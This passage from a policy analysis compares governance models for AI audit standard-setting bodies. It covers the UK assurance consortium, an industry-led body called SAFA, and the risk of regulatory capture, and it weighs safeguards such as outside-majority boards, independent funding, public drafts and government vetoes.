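
Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* notes that UKAS did not accredit any of the existing certifications for AI assurance, so quality was an obvious concern. The government considered three ways of improving it, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025). It chose to develop the profession first. It decided not to certify audit firms yet, because the market was too young for requirements that would suit all of them, as the law firm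 Wiggin (2025) explains.

It therefore set up a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* names UKAS, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory among the founding members. The consortium is working on a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills auditors need, and a map of the information they need to see, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. In June 2026 the trade association techUK took charge of the consortium's industry advisory group, a role it describes in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

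The map of information could be very useful for protecting trade secrets, because a company that knew in advance what auditors would ask for could prepare a reading room or remove customers' names before the audit began. But the consortium can't make a company provide any of that information. One of its first-year tasks is to recommend how organisations should adopt its work, so binding rules are a long way off. Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, and later ministers may have other plans.

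A government could go further and set binding standards itself. In the United States, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal regulator that would do this after considering industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent research. The regulator could never lower standards below a level already set. This would prevent a later administration from quietly weakening them, but the regulator would have to define the level by what an audit achieves. If it instead required a particular test, and models began passing it without becoming safer, auditors would have to keep running it.

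### How the four models compare

These ratings are rough judgements, since only the private standards and the UK consortium exist so far.

| | Developers (SAFA) | Accountants and ISO | Government-backed nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from developers | Low | Moderate, since clients pay for their audits | High, if outsiders have a majority | High, but exposed to politics |
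| Expertise | High on models | High on auditing, lower on frontier models | High, if it can pay market salaries | High on weapons and intelligence, but hard to recruit engineers |
| Speed | Quick to start, with little pressure to revise | Quarterly tests for AIUC-1, years for ISO | Slow to start, then faster | Usually slow |
| Power to compel access | Over members only | None | Yes, if a law grants it | Yes, if a law grants it |
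| Companies' willingness to share secrets | High, unless rivals' staff could see them | High for routine documents | Fairly high, with strict confidentiality rules | Mixed |

A company may hesitate to show its weaknesses to a government that can use them to stop a sale. Thomas recalls that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model in June 2026, and lifted the controls after informal negotiations. A company that expected such treatment might put less in writing, though some people would consider the episode a good reason to involve the government.

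Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to let developers control the board, because members can vote on audit standards without seeing anyone's secrets. To decide whether auditors should read training logs, a member has to know what such logs usually contain, but not what Google's contain. Only the inspectors who check an audit and the referees who settle disputes over redactions need to see confidential material. They could be specialists with security clearance, working under a board that includes academics, trade unionists or foreign officials.

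Who should control the board depends partly on whether it also tests models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They recommend that separate institutions, with separate funding, write safety specifications and evaluate models. SAFA's working group has not decided whether to run tests. If SAFA does not run them, it would hold far fewer secrets, and companies would have less reason to object to outsiders on its board.

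### The charge of capture

A standards body is captured when the companies it regulates steer its rules for their own benefit. This can happen without bad intent. If everyone on the board has worked for a developer, a rule that would be awkward for developers may seem unreasonable.

A board captured by the companies it regulates can set rules that are too lenient. For example, SAFA's members might agree that auditors need only black-box access because anything more would endanger trade secrets. Each company could then truthfully advertise that a certified auditor had checked its models to the industry's standard. Stan reports that Bill Gates and others have said self-regulation is not enough for AI.

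Companies that capture the board can also make its rules too demanding, if the rules mainly burden their competitors. A compulsory audit that costs $1 million is a minor expense for Google but could stop a start-up from releasing a model. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Some makers of open-source models similarly worry that they may have no say in how SAFA would decide which models need evaluation.

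Defenders of industry-led standards reply that the developers have most of the expertise. Thomas says a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much. People who have never trained a frontier model could easily demand records that don't exist or overlook the ones that matter.

Developers do not have all the relevant expertise. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledges that the federal government has capabilities no private company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and expertise in defending against chemical and biological weapons. National safety institutes are also building governments' technical knowledge, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. And a board can use developers' expertise without giving them control. Their engineers could draft a rule, explain it to the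 members and leave before the vote.

The other reply is that a government body may be worse. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any federal supervisor will be under political control. A president could appoint members who want no audits, or use an audit to punish a company for criticising the administration. Governments can also be slow, as the UK's cautious first steps suggest. These are good arguments against giving one government complete control, but they do not show that developers should have it.

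### Which safeguards answer which charge?

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses best | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outside majority | Lenient rules | Outsiders may hope for jobs in the industry |
| Independent funding | Threats to withdraw money | The new funder may want influence |
| Public drafts | Rules that shut out competitors | The board may ignore the comments |
| Government veto | Lenient rules that the board has already approved | Political interference and delay |
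| Long, staggered terms | Political interference | A poor member is hard to remove |

Outside members need a comfortable majority. With FINRA's split of 12 public and 10 industry governors, the industry side needs only two public votes to win. Nguyen and colleagues describe "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest, so the board comes to favor the industry even though the official split stays the same. To prevent this, members could declare their financial interests every year and agree not to work for a developer for some time after they leave.

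Thomas proposes that a new independent member need the support of most industry governors as well as most independent ones. This would produce members whom the industry respects, but it would also let developers block anyone with a record of being hard on them, which largely defeats the purpose of having independent members. Developers could instead have a right to object on specific grounds, such as a candidate owning shares in a competitor.

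How the board is funded matters as much as who votes on it. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis, through fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They want only non-industry money to pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", but would let developers fund shared testing equipment. This division is affordable because, at Thomas's figure of $1 million per expert, 20 experts working only on standards would cost $20 million a year, while large-scale testing also needs a great deal of computing power.

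Thomas would accept industry money if no developer could withhold it, and proposes a compulsory levy on companies that provide computing power, with upper and lower limits set by law. Google both provides computing power and develops AI, so the levy would not be entirely independent of developers, but Google could not stop paying if it disliked a rule. The levy seems a more dependable source of money than donations, though it requires legislation.

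Publishing draft rules is the easiest safeguard. An audit standard contains no trade secrets, so the board can publish a proposed rule and the reasons for it without exposing any company. A start-up could then point out that it couldn't afford to meet a requirement, or an auditor could say that the requirement was too vague to check. If a developer needed confidential details to explain its objection, it could give them to the board's staff and publish a summary. A month for comments would slow the board a little, but in urgent cases it could issue guidance first and consult afterwards.

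A government veto is the strongest check on lenient rules and the one most open to abuse. A veto is safer if the government can reject a rule but not rewrite it, must publish its reasons and must decide by a deadline. Some courts have indicated that a government supervisor must be able to edit a private body's binding rules, so Thomas would allow edits but limit their subjects and let courts review disputes. Even a narrow veto would let an administration that opposed all regulation block every new rule. The board would then have to keep using its old standards or offer the new ones as voluntary guidance.

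None of these safeguards gives an auditor access to a company that refuses it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a partial solution that needs no new law. Developers would sign multi-year agreements that tie their funding to access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw the funding or the access. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could write such a commitment into SAFA's founding rules, along with an outside majority and public drafts. They could also agree now to accept a government veto if Congress later creates a supervisor. This would be much easier before the launch than after SAFA had certified its first auditors, because by then some members and auditors would have an interest in keeping the rules as they were.
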